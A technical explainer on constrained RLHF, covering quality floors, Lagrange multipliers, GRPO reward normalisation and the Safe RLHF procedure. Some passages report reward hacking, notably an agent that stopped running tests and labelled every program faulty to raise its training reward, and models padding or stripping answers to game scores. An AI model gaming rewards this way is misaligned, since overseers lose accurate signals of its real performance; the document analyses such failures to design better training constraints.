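# Constrained RLHF with helpfulness and quality floors for language models and agents

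## What a quality floor is and why training can push a model below it

A quality floor is a training constraint that requires some measured quality of a language model's output, such as accuracy or helpfulness, to stay at or above a set level while training optimises something else. Developers want one because they often have good reasons to reward a model for giving less. Long answers are expensive, some answers do harm, and an agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter) costs more with every call. Penalising these things cuts waste, but it can also cut useful content.

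Suppose a student asks a model to solve √(x + 4) = x − 2 and show the method. Squaring both sides gives x = 0 or x = 5, and substituting both values into the original equation shows that 0 fails. The developers train the model with a common reward, described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), that gives a correct answer 1 minus a small factor γ times its length in tokens and a wrong answer 0. At γ = 0.001, a 240-token solution that includes the check earns 0.76, and a 90-token solution that goes straight to x = 5 earns 0.91. In setups like the one in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), only the final answer has to match the key. Leaving out the check therefore doesn't reduce the reward for correctness, and training teaches the model to leave it out. Measured accuracy stays the same, but the student no longer sees the step that would prevent a mistake on the next problem.

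The numbers in that case are invented, but *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder loss from a real training run. It describes ARBITER, an agent trained to look for bugs in competition programs by writing and running its own tests. With a length penalty applied continuously, the median response shrank from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and the median number of turns from 10 to 7. The share of faulty programs that the agent broke fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. This is a single comparison, and some developers would accept a three-point loss for a quarter fewer tokens. But the penalty itself set no limit on the loss, which could have been ten points.

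### The floor and the pressures on it

A floor sets that limit in advance. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, write one for models that reason at length before answering:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\text{length}(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{correct}(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{correct}(y_{\text{ref}})] - \varepsilon$$

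Here y is a response from the model in training, y_ref is a response from a frozen copy of the original model, and ε is the loss of accuracy the developers will accept. The right-hand side is the threshold. A floor protects only the qualities it measures. This one measures accuracy, and the 90-token solution counts as correct, so the floor would not help the student.

Part of the objective rewards the model for giving less, and this pressure comes in three main kinds: length, refusal and cost. There are good reasons to discourage length. Every token takes a full pass through the model, so time, energy and price grow roughly in line with length; *Beyond Truncation* (2026) puts the energy at about 1.9 joules per token for one small model. Ordinary training also tends to make models wordy, because longer answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, as *Reinforcement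 Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains. But a penalty on tokens applies to useful content as well as padding, and *Beyond Token Length* (2025) attributes a marked drop in accuracy under such a penalty to overly brief or incomplete solutions.

Limits on harm push a model toward refusing, because a refusal is an easy way to stay within the limit whether or not the request was dangerous. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) varied the limit and found that a looser one raised the model's helpfulness score and lowered its harmlessness score. Both scores are automatic and neither counts refusals, so the results show a trade-off but not how much of it is due to refusals.

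Cost pressure applies mostly to agents, where the cost may include turns and tool calls as well as tokens. The resulting damage can be hard to detect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two changes to its coding agent in the spring of 2026. The company first lowered the default effort, a setting that governs how long the model thinks, because long waits made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had given slightly weaker results with much less delay. Users complained, and the company restored the higher default. It then told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no regression, but a broader set of evaluations, run after the release, included one that showed a 3% drop for two models. Neither change involved training, but a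 training run that relied on the original tests would have missed the same loss.

### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

Developers usually apply pressures and floors to a model through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The policy is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. A rollout is one response sampled during training or, for an agent, one full run with all its tool calls.

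When a task has no answer key, the reward has to come from people, and people cannot score millions of rollouts. Developers therefore train a reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared. It learns to score the preferred response in each pair higher, and it can then score responses that nobody has read. In the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that Lambert describes, developers first teach a model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and train the reward model, and finally adjust the policy so that its rollouts score higher.

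The reward model makes errors, and a policy that maximises its score will drift towards the responses it overrates. RLHF usually counters this with a KL penalty, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes into the objective as follows:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \right]$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, often the model before this stage. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. This limits overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

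A KL penalty does not set a quality floor, however, because it measures how far the policy is from the reference model, not how good its solutions are. Suppose the reference model already left out the student's check in one solution out of five. A policy that always leaves it out, and otherwise writes as before, has a divergence of ln 5, or about 1.6. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.08, while the shorter solutions raise the average reward by 0.12, so training still favors leaving out the check.

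Much of the work on length and cost uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO differs from earlier methods mainly in dropping the critic, a second network that estimates expected reward, and comparing rollouts with one another instead (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). For each prompt, it samples a group of rollouts, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes rollouts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

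Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel out a reduction in the length penalty. Suppose a group contains four correct solutions to the student's equation, two with the check and two without. Their rewards are 0.76, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.91, which GRPO converts to −1, −1, +1 and +1. If γ is ten times smaller, the rewards become 0.976 and 0.991, but the standard deviation is also ten times smaller, so the results are again −1 and +1. *Think Dense, Not Long* explains that γ is kept small to stop length from dominating the reward. On prompts that the model always gets right, only length separates the rewards, so a small γ doesn't prevent this unless the developers drop the division, as some variants of GRPO do.

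### Constraints and the multiplier

A constraint deals with this differently, by stating how much quality has to remain. The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, a decision problem with one quantity to maximise and limits on the expected values of others. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, fit it to language models. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token, the reward R stands for helpfulness, and each cost C_k measures one kind of violation, such as toxicity. Leaving out the discount that the full version applies to later steps, the problem reads:

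$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le H_k \;\text{ for each } k$$

where H_k is the threshold for cost k. Safe RLHF, a procedure from 2023, has this form, with helpfulness as the reward and harm as the cost. A quality floor fits the same frame with the sign reversed: keeping average quality above a threshold is the same as keeping its negative below one. The limits apply to expected values, so a policy can satisfy them and still give some users very poor answers.

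The usual tool for enforcing such a limit is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ that acts as an adjustable price. To shorten responses while keeping a quality q at or above a threshold τ, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\text{length}(y)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[q(y)] - \tau\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

and keeps adjusting λ as it goes. While quality sits below τ, λ rises and quality counts for more in each update. Once quality clears τ, λ falls and shortening takes over again. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* plots this pattern for a limit on harm: the multiplier climbed while the model's cost exceeded the threshold and came down after the cost had dropped below it. The token charge γ was a price too, but a fixed one that somebody had to guess. With a multiplier the developers choose the level of quality, and the training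 run searches for the price.

A constraint protects only the quantity it covers. *LACONIC* (2026) uses the same method to maximise task reward within an average token budget, so its multiplier penalises token use. This guards against long answers but sets no floor on quality. If the budget is too tight for the task, quality falls even though the constraint still holds. A quality floor can also be enforced without a multiplier. Wu and colleagues found that a badly tuned multiplier made training oscillate or become overcautious, and their method instead switches between shortening outputs and restoring accuracy, depending on which side of the threshold the model is on.

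### What a floor can protect

Correctness is the easiest quality to keep above a floor, at least where an answer key or a program can check the result. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) set floors of 75% correct for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 90% for one with 3 billion and 95% for one with 7 billion. The smaller models got lower floors because no policy can meet a floor beyond the model's ability.

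A complete answer contains everything the user needs, and the student's short solution shows that an answer can be correct but incomplete. Completeness is also harder to score than correctness. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to procedures, with an extra reward for staying near the length of a reference text. Without the length reward, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.0 on the benchmark instead of 48.6, and its responses were about one and a half times the reference length. The paper attributes the gain to gaming the score through verbosity. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the added text was useful.

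Human judgments of helpfulness cover more than either of these, including tone and relevance, and a reward model can estimate them as a score. A floor on that score then reflects the raters' preferences, including their preference for longer responses. For agents, the floor can also use task success, such as whether the repaired program passes its tests or whether the input that ARBITER proposes breaks the program under review. These checks are hard to pass with fluent text alone, but they miss whatever the developers did not think to test.

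Effort means tokens, reasoning steps, turns or tool calls. It is easy to count, and a floor on it is mathematically possible. But effort is an input that has no value to the user in itself, and more of it does not reliably improve the answer. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) reviews several studies in which very long reasoning did not consistently improve results and the best length varied with the task. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that predicts search queries, notes that a short chain of reasoning may come from an obvious case or a lazy guess, while a long one may be repetitive or may contain an inference that the answer needs. A model rewarded for reaching a target length can fill the space with repetition.

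Effort is still worth monitoring because a drop can signal a problem. In another run, Deng and colleagues rewarded their agent only for the right verdict on each program. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, calling every program faulty was usually right. Tool calls fell from 4.9 per rollout to below one and the training reward rose, while accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The drop in tool calls was a good clue that the agent had stopped testing. Requiring a minimum number of calls would have been a poor solution, because an agent can run a few useless tests and then guess. The researchers instead reserved three-quarters of the reward on faulty programs for providing an input that breaks the program.

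For a constraint to preserve helpfulness while training pushes a model towards shorter, safer or cheaper output, at least two conditions have to hold. First, the measured quality has to include what the user needs, such as the step the student needs in the equation example. Second, the floor has to hold outside the training data. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the models met every threshold on the training set, but their performance shifted slightly in the final evaluation.

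## Deciding what to maximise and what to hold above a floor

A developer who can measure the quality q and cost c of a model's responses, where cost may mean length, harm or tool calls, has to decide which to optimise and which to constrain. They can maximise mean quality within a limit on mean cost, as Safe RLHF does, or minimise mean cost while keeping mean quality at or above a floor τ. Only the second option guarantees a minimum mean quality, because under the first, quality can fall as low as the limit on cost requires.

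Suppose a model has two ways of answering a prompt. A full answer has a quality of 1.0 and takes 800 tokens, and a stub has a quality of 0.4 and takes 200. If the developers limit mean length to 500 tokens, the best policy gives the full answer half of the time, and mean quality is 0.70, a figure nobody chose. If the prompts get harder and a full answer takes 1,000 tokens, the same limit allows full answers only 37.5% of the time, and mean quality drops to about 0.63. If the developers instead minimise length with a floor of 0.85 on mean quality, the policy gives the full answer 75% of the time in both cases, and mean length rises from 650 to 800 tokens.

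In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to maximise accuracy while holding mean response length to a target. A 4-billion-parameter model started at 75.5% accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems. It lost 1.0 point with a target of 12,000 tokens and 5.5 points with a target of 8,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 points with a target of 4,000. The researchers chose the target lengths and could learn each one's effect on accuracy only by training and testing the model.

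Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, put the threshold on performance instead. Each training question has its own length budget, which shrinks if the model got the question right at least 80% of the time in the previous round and otherwise returns to the maximum. The output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model became 65% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 15%, averaged over five benchmarks. The model also received 6,400 more steps of mathematics training, which may explain the gain in accuracy, so we can't credit it to the floor.

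Training gives no credit for quality above a floor. In *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied a system that sends each query to a cheap model and passes it on to an expensive one when the cheap model's confidence is low. They proved that the cheapest rule for doing this passes on only as many queries as it must to meet a limit on the error rate, so the error rate ends up exactly at the limit unless the cheap model meets it alone. Similarly, a policy that minimises length under a quality floor of 0.85 will settle at 0.85. Developers should therefore set the floor at the quality they want users to get, which may be higher than the lowest quality they would tolerate.

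Minimising harm subject to a floor on helpfulness also puts no upper limit on harm. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) lists "safety subject to a helpfulness requirement" among the uses of its method. That could be reasonable where the harm is mild rudeness, but not where it is instructions for a weapon. Developers can set a harm limit and a helpfulness floor together, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) allows for any number of such thresholds. However, the thresholds may be incompatible. In the example, a floor of 0.85 needs 650 tokens on average, so no policy can meet it within a 500-token limit.

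### Four ways to combine two scores

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each rollout, so developers have to combine quality and token use. In the table, c is the number of tokens used, in hundreds, and s is a saving score between 0 and 1 that rises as token use falls.

| Method | Reward for one response | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | w·q − c | The weight does not say how much quality will remain |
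| Gate | s if q ≥ t, otherwise 0 | Responses may pass the gate less and less often |
| Product | q·s | A large saving can make up for poor quality |
| Constraint with a multiplier | λ·q − c, with λ adjusted during training | The floor holds only on average |

A weighted sum gives the full answer w − 8 and the stub 0.4w − 2, which are equal at w = 10, so raising the weight from 9 to 11 changes the higher-scoring answer from the stub to the full one. Real training covers many prompts that switch at different weights, so the change is usually more gradual, but the effect of a weight is still hard to predict. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model one point for a correct answer and a second reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, training with GRPO cut the share of overlong answers from 85.6%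 to 2.1%, and accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by less than half a percentage point, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the pressure to be short. Liu and colleagues think this is because a short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one.

GRPO's normalisation makes the weights even harder to interpret. In a group of two rollouts where one earns no reward, the other gets the same normalised score whether it earns one reward or both. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* adds that if training sums the scores before normalising them, changing one weight changes the effective weights of all the others. Both papers recommend normalising each score separately. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of annotated training logs, reports the opposite: four variants with separate normalisation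 all did worse than a baseline that counted side rewards only when the answer was correct. This isn't a clean test, because one variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

Some responses never score highest under any fixed weight. A third answer in the example, with a quality of 0.65 and 500 tokens, would score 1.5 at w = 10, while the full answer and the stub each score 2. At any other weight, it would fall further behind the better of the two. If the developers wanted every answer to reach 0.6, this one would do so with the fewest tokens, but no weighted sum would select it. *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that weighted sums reach only the convex part of a trade-off curve and can't give one goal strict priority over another.

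A gate gives quality priority within each response, because a short answer gets no reward unless it passes. But the gate doesn't set how often responses have to pass. Suppose a quick attempt at a problem is right 30% of the time and has a saving score of 0.9, while a careful attempt is right 80% of the time and has a saving score of 0.3. The average reward is 0.27 for the quick attempt and 0.24 for the careful one, so training favors the quick attempt.

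Liu and colleagues avoid this by keeping a full point for correctness outside the gate, which changes the averages to 0.57 and 1.04. With this reward, their model reached 53.3% on AIME under GRPO, and 57.7% when they also normalised each reward separately. But the model used more tokens, and with separate normalisation 12.3% of its answers were overlong, compared with 0.2% without the gate.

*Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter gate that applies length pressure to a prompt only when every rollout on it is correct. This protects hard prompts from length pressure, but it also does not discourage padding on any prompt the model sometimes gets wrong. On hard prompts, a gate without a separate quality reward also gives a near miss and a useless answer the same zero, so if all the rollouts fail, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

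Multiplying two scores gives a high reward only if both are high, which is why Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply helpfulness by safety when training OpenAI's models. If one score can only be 0 or 1, it acts as a gate, because a 0 makes the whole reward 0. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) gates its reward on format, so a response in the wrong format gets nothing, however safe or useful it is.

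When both factors vary continuously, a high value of one can compensate for a low value of the other. Suppose the saving score is the unused share of a 1,000-token allowance. The full answer then scores 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 and the stub scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so training favors the stub. With a 2,000-token allowance, they score 0.60 and 0.36, so training favors the full answer. The outcome depends on the size of the allowance, which developers might easily treat as a detail.

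With a multiplier-based constraint, each response's reward is also a weighted sum, but training adjusts the weight to hold mean quality at the threshold. In the example, one user in four still gets a stub.

### The best policy under a floor

With a KL penalty in the objective, the best policy under a floor has an exact formula. The problem is now

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[c(y)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[q(y)] \ge \tau$$

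Bringing in the floor with a multiplier λ and reversing the sign turns this into a maximisation:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\lambda q(y) - c(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\tau$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so it plays no part in choosing one. For a given prompt, the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, and a second multiplier μ takes care of that. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

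$$\lambda q(y) - c(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0$$

Solving for π and collecting the constants into one number Z(x) gives the optimal policy for that λ:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big((\lambda q(y) - c(y))/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

This is the reference policy with its response probabilities adjusted. Higher quality raises a response's probability at a rate set by λ, higher cost lowers it, and a larger β weakens both effects. Latham and Moharrami derive the same form for any pair of scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, so a floor can make good answers more common but can't add answers that the original model never gives.

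In the example, let the full answer and the stub be equally likely at the start, with β = 2. Their costs are 8 and 2, so the odds of a full answer against a stub are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{full})}{\pi(\text{stub})} = \exp\!\left(\frac{0.6\lambda - 6}{2}\right)$$

Without a floor, λ is 0 and the odds are e⁻³, or about 0.05. The full answer appears about 5% of the time and mean quality is 0.43, even though the KL penalty ties the model to a reference policy that gives the full answer half of the time. A floor of 0.85 requires the full answer 75% of the time, which means odds of 3. Setting the exponent equal to ln 3 gives

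$$\lambda = \frac{6 + 2\ln 3}{0.6} \approx 13.7$$

A real model has too many possible responses to list, so we have to search for λ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do this for a harm limit without retraining the model. They sample several responses to each of a small set of prompts and estimate the average harm for any given multiplier. Average harm never rises as the multiplier increases, so a binary search finds the right value. Binary search also works for a quality floor, because mean quality never falls as λ increases.

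The formula assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but Li, Ju and Shroff note that the problem is no longer concave once the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters. Training may therefore stop well short of the optimum the formula describes. Latham and Moharrami stress that even at that optimum, the guarantee covers only the average over a given set of prompts.

### The multiplier as a price

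At the optimum, the multiplier λ is the rate at which the minimum of the objective rises as the floor is raised. Chittepu and colleagues call the corresponding multiplier for harm a "shadow price". In the example, λ is measured in hundreds of tokens per unit of quality, so raising the floor from 0.85 to 0.86 adds the equivalent of about 13.7 tokens to the minimum. About 10 of these are actual tokens, because the policy has to give the full answer more often. The other 3.7 are extra KL penalty for moving further from the reference policy.

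| Floor on mean quality | Share of full answers | Mean length (tokens) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 228 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 500 | 10.0 |
| 0.85 | 75% | 650 | 13.7 |
| 0.95 | 92% | 750 | 18.0 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 790 | 23.6 |

A multiplier of zero means that the policy would meet the floor even without the constraint. As the floor approaches 1.0, the multiplier grows without limit, because the policy would have to stop giving stubs altogether. Proofs usually rule out such cases by assuming Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that scores strictly above the floor. A multiplier that keeps rising during training can be a sign that the floor is unreachable.

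Developers who are unsure where to set the quality floor can check how much of the maximised objective they would lose by raising it. Raising the floor by 0.01 loses much more at 0.99 than at 0.85, and they can decide whether the extra quality is worth the loss.

### When a fixed weight gives the same result

If the developers had fixed w at 13.7 from the start, they would have reached the same policy. This holds whenever the objective is strictly concave, as it is with a KL penalty, and Slater's condition holds. Latham and Moharrami show that the constrained problem then has a single best policy, which also solves the weighted problem at the right λ. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a constraint on the mix of perspectives in a model's answers.

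Without the KL penalty, a fixed weight may not be equivalent to a constraint. In the example, every mixture of full answers and stubs ties at w = 10, and any other weight selects one answer all the time, so no fixed weight singles out the 75% mixture that the floor requires. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that a fixed weight can do this the "scalarization fallacy". The best policy under a constraint may have to be random, whereas a problem with one fixed reward always has a deterministic best policy. In a small case in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the constrained optimum is a random policy that takes one action with probability two-thirds. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) works through a problem in which no choice of weights is equivalent to the constraints.

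With the right weight, the weighted problem still gives the correct minimum token use. At w = 10, that is 650 tokens for a 0.85 floor. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) credits Paternain and colleagues with the general result that, in constrained reinforcement learning, there is no gap between the optimal values of the constrained problem and its dual. But knowing the minimum doesn't tell the developers which of the tied policies to use. These ties matter in practice because some training runs for shorter reasoning, including those of Gao and colleagues and the LEASH runs, leave out the KL penalty.

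Even where a fixed weight would give the same policy, developers still have to find it, and it's only right for one model and one set of prompts. Suppose again that the prompts get harder and a full answer takes 1,000 tokens. With the weight still at 13.7, the model gives the full answer only about 52% of the time, and mean quality falls to 0.71. A multiplier would rise to about 17 and bring quality back to 0.85. If the model instead learned to give the full answer in 600 tokens, the fixed weight would push quality up to 0.93, using tokens that the developers wanted to save. The multiplier would fall to about 10.3.

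The LEASH experiments compare fixed and adjustable multipliers directly, although the constraint is a limit on length. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the adjustable multiplier gave higher accuracy (33.9% against 31.5%) and shorter responses (5,873 tokens against 6,635). On the larger model with the 8,000-token target, the results were almost identical, with accuracies of 70.1% and 69.9% and about 12,000 tokens each. The experiments used only one fixed value in each setting, so a better-chosen value might have closed the gap on the smaller model.

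*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the Lagrangian approach doesn't guarantee a policy that is both safe and optimal. It avoids the search for a multiplier by using a fixed penalty that applies only while expected harm exceeds its limit. For a quality floor, the equivalent penalty would be a fixed weight times the shortfall, and zero once quality reaches the threshold. In the example, any weight above 13.7 would hold quality at 0.85, so the developers would need only an upper bound on the multiplier. That bound still has to hold if the prompts get harder, and a very large weight can make training unstable because noise in the quality estimate can switch a heavy penalty on or off near the threshold.

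## Safe RLHF as the model procedure

Several later methods build on Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness within a limit on harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Safe RLHF*, was the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. The 2024 conference version adds further tests. In this method, raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, and the developers train one scoring model on each set of judgments. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both the policy and a multiplier on harm.

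### Separate judgments of help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, a rater who compares two responses has to weigh harm against help. Suppose a user asks how to steal from a shop, and one response gives a detailed plan while the other refuses. The plan is more helpful and the refusal is safer, so two careful raters can disagree about which is better. In Safe RLHF, raters rank the responses separately for helpfulness and safety. The data come from a companion project described in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Raters in that project had instructions to ignore safety and even correctness when ranking helpfulness, so the detailed plan ranks higher on helpfulness.

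Before ranking anything, raters check each prompt and response together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations, financial crime and self-harm. A response counts as safe only if the pair poses no risk in any category. A response to a harmful prompt can therefore still be safe, for example if it rebuts a racist claim. Raters must then rank every safe response above every unsafe one for harmlessness. The team first asked for labels and rankings in one step, but raters and researchers disagreed so often about what was harmless that many of the rankings were unusable. Splitting the work into two steps raised agreement by about 15%.

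The larger BeaverTails release has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 question-and-answer pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons for each ranking. The prompts come from collections that people wrote to provoke harmful replies. A successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025), has both separate and single overall rankings.

The evidence that separate rankings are more reliable is mixed. Dai and colleagues report that raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. But in the larger BeaverTails release, agreement was only 62.4% for helpfulness and 60.9% for harmlessness. Raters agreed more often (81.7%) on whether a response was safe at all.

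### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model learns helpfulness from comparisons alone. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Only the difference matters. Scores of 5 and 3 give the same loss as scores of 1 and −1, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The model can rank responses, but no particular score means "good enough".

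A limit on harm needs a number that separates safe from unsafe. The cost model, which scores harm, therefore adds a term for each response's safety label:

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the more harmful response, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. A harmful response with a cost of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss through its label term, while with a cost of −2 it adds about 2.13. For a safe response, these values are reversed. Training therefore moves the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, while the first term still ranks responses within each group.

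Dai and colleagues tested a model trained without the label terms, on the harmlessness comparisons alone. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly, but the sign of its score matched the safety label only 55.4% of the time, not much better than chance. With the label terms, the first-round cost model ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly and matched 95.6% of the labels. In the next two rounds, the label match dropped to about 85%.

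A quality floor needs a similar anchor. The reward model in Safe RLHF has none, so requiring a mean helpfulness score of at least 2 would have no clear meaning. Developers could ask raters whether each response is good enough and train the reward model on those labels as well. They could also set the floor relative to a reference model's responses to the same prompts, so that any constant added to a prompt's scores cancels out.

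### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues first write the goal as a constraint on every response:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } x \text{ and } y$$

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy. Under this constraint, one harmful response to one prompt is a violation. They then replace it, saying only that guaranteeing safety for all possible responses is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. It is easy to see why. A language model gives almost every possible text some small probability, and these training runs sampled two responses per prompt, so training could neither rule out harmful responses nor check for all of them. The constraint that they actually train on is

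$$\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

which limits the average cost to −d. The offset d is a setting that the developers choose, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. The threshold −d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

This step replaces a requirement on each response with a requirement on the average cost. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and the tenth has a cost of 6, the average is −3 and the constraint holds, although one response in ten is harmful. Dai and colleagues introduced d to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only loosely. Even if no response can have a cost below −10, an average of −3 is possible with nearly 70% of responses just above zero. How much harm the limit prevents depends on how the costs are distributed, so developers have to measure the share of harmful responses separately.

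Later work has tried to tighten the constraint. Peng, Guo and colleagues call the problem with averages "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) reuses the Safe RLHF data with a probabilistic constraint.

### Updating the policy and the multiplier

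Safe RLHF enforces this limit with a multiplier λ, and training updates the policy and λ in turn. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. The policy is then updated with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move it. In effect, each response earns

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda}$$

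At λ = 1, helpfulness and harm have equal weight, and at λ = 4, harm has 80% of the total weight. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large λ from making the updates too large. Training also applies the KL penalty to both scores so that its weight does not depend on λ.

The multiplier then moves according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

where α is a step size and J_C is the expected cost plus d, which training estimates from a moving average of recent costs. Suppose that in the first round λ is 1 and the average cost is 2, against a threshold of 0. With α = 0.01, the logarithm rises by 0.02 and λ becomes 1.02. If the average cost were −2, λ would fall to 0.98. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. It also makes a small multiplier slow to recover: at λ = 0.1, the same excess cost of 2 would raise it by only 0.2%.

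During reinforcement learning, the policy also keeps training on the instruction-following examples used to train the original model, which helps it keep its general abilities. The weight on this additional training loss was 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The extra training may well have preserved some helpfulness, but it does not set a minimum level of helpfulness.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

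Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions and readily gives both safe and harmful answers. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses and judgments, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the policy. From the second round, they also red-teamed the latest model, attacking it with prompts designed to draw out harm, and added the successful attacks to the prompt set. Prompts unrelated to safety made up 27% to 30% of the mix in every round. The annotation cost about $70,000 in total, and the computing equipment cost about $120,000.

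On the researchers' own evaluation set, crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of those from the final model, Beaver-v3. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Gain of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | +364 | +245 |
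| Harmlessness (Elo points) | +238 | +268 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 points means winning about 80%. In the third round, responses became more helpful while most stayed on the safe side of zero, which is consistent with how the multiplier should work.

The fall in harmful responses is too large for small flaws in the evaluation to explain, but it may depend on how users sample from the model. Ji and colleagues found that a model they trained with Safe RLHF gave some harmful answers at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, and was much safer at 0.001. The researchers also used a safeguard besides the constraint, and didn't rely on the multiplier alone to decide when to stop. They compared versions of the model from different points in each run, using a small human evaluation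 and automatic scores, and picked one that was well trained but not yet overoptimized. They did the same for the competing methods, so this doesn't bias the comparisons.

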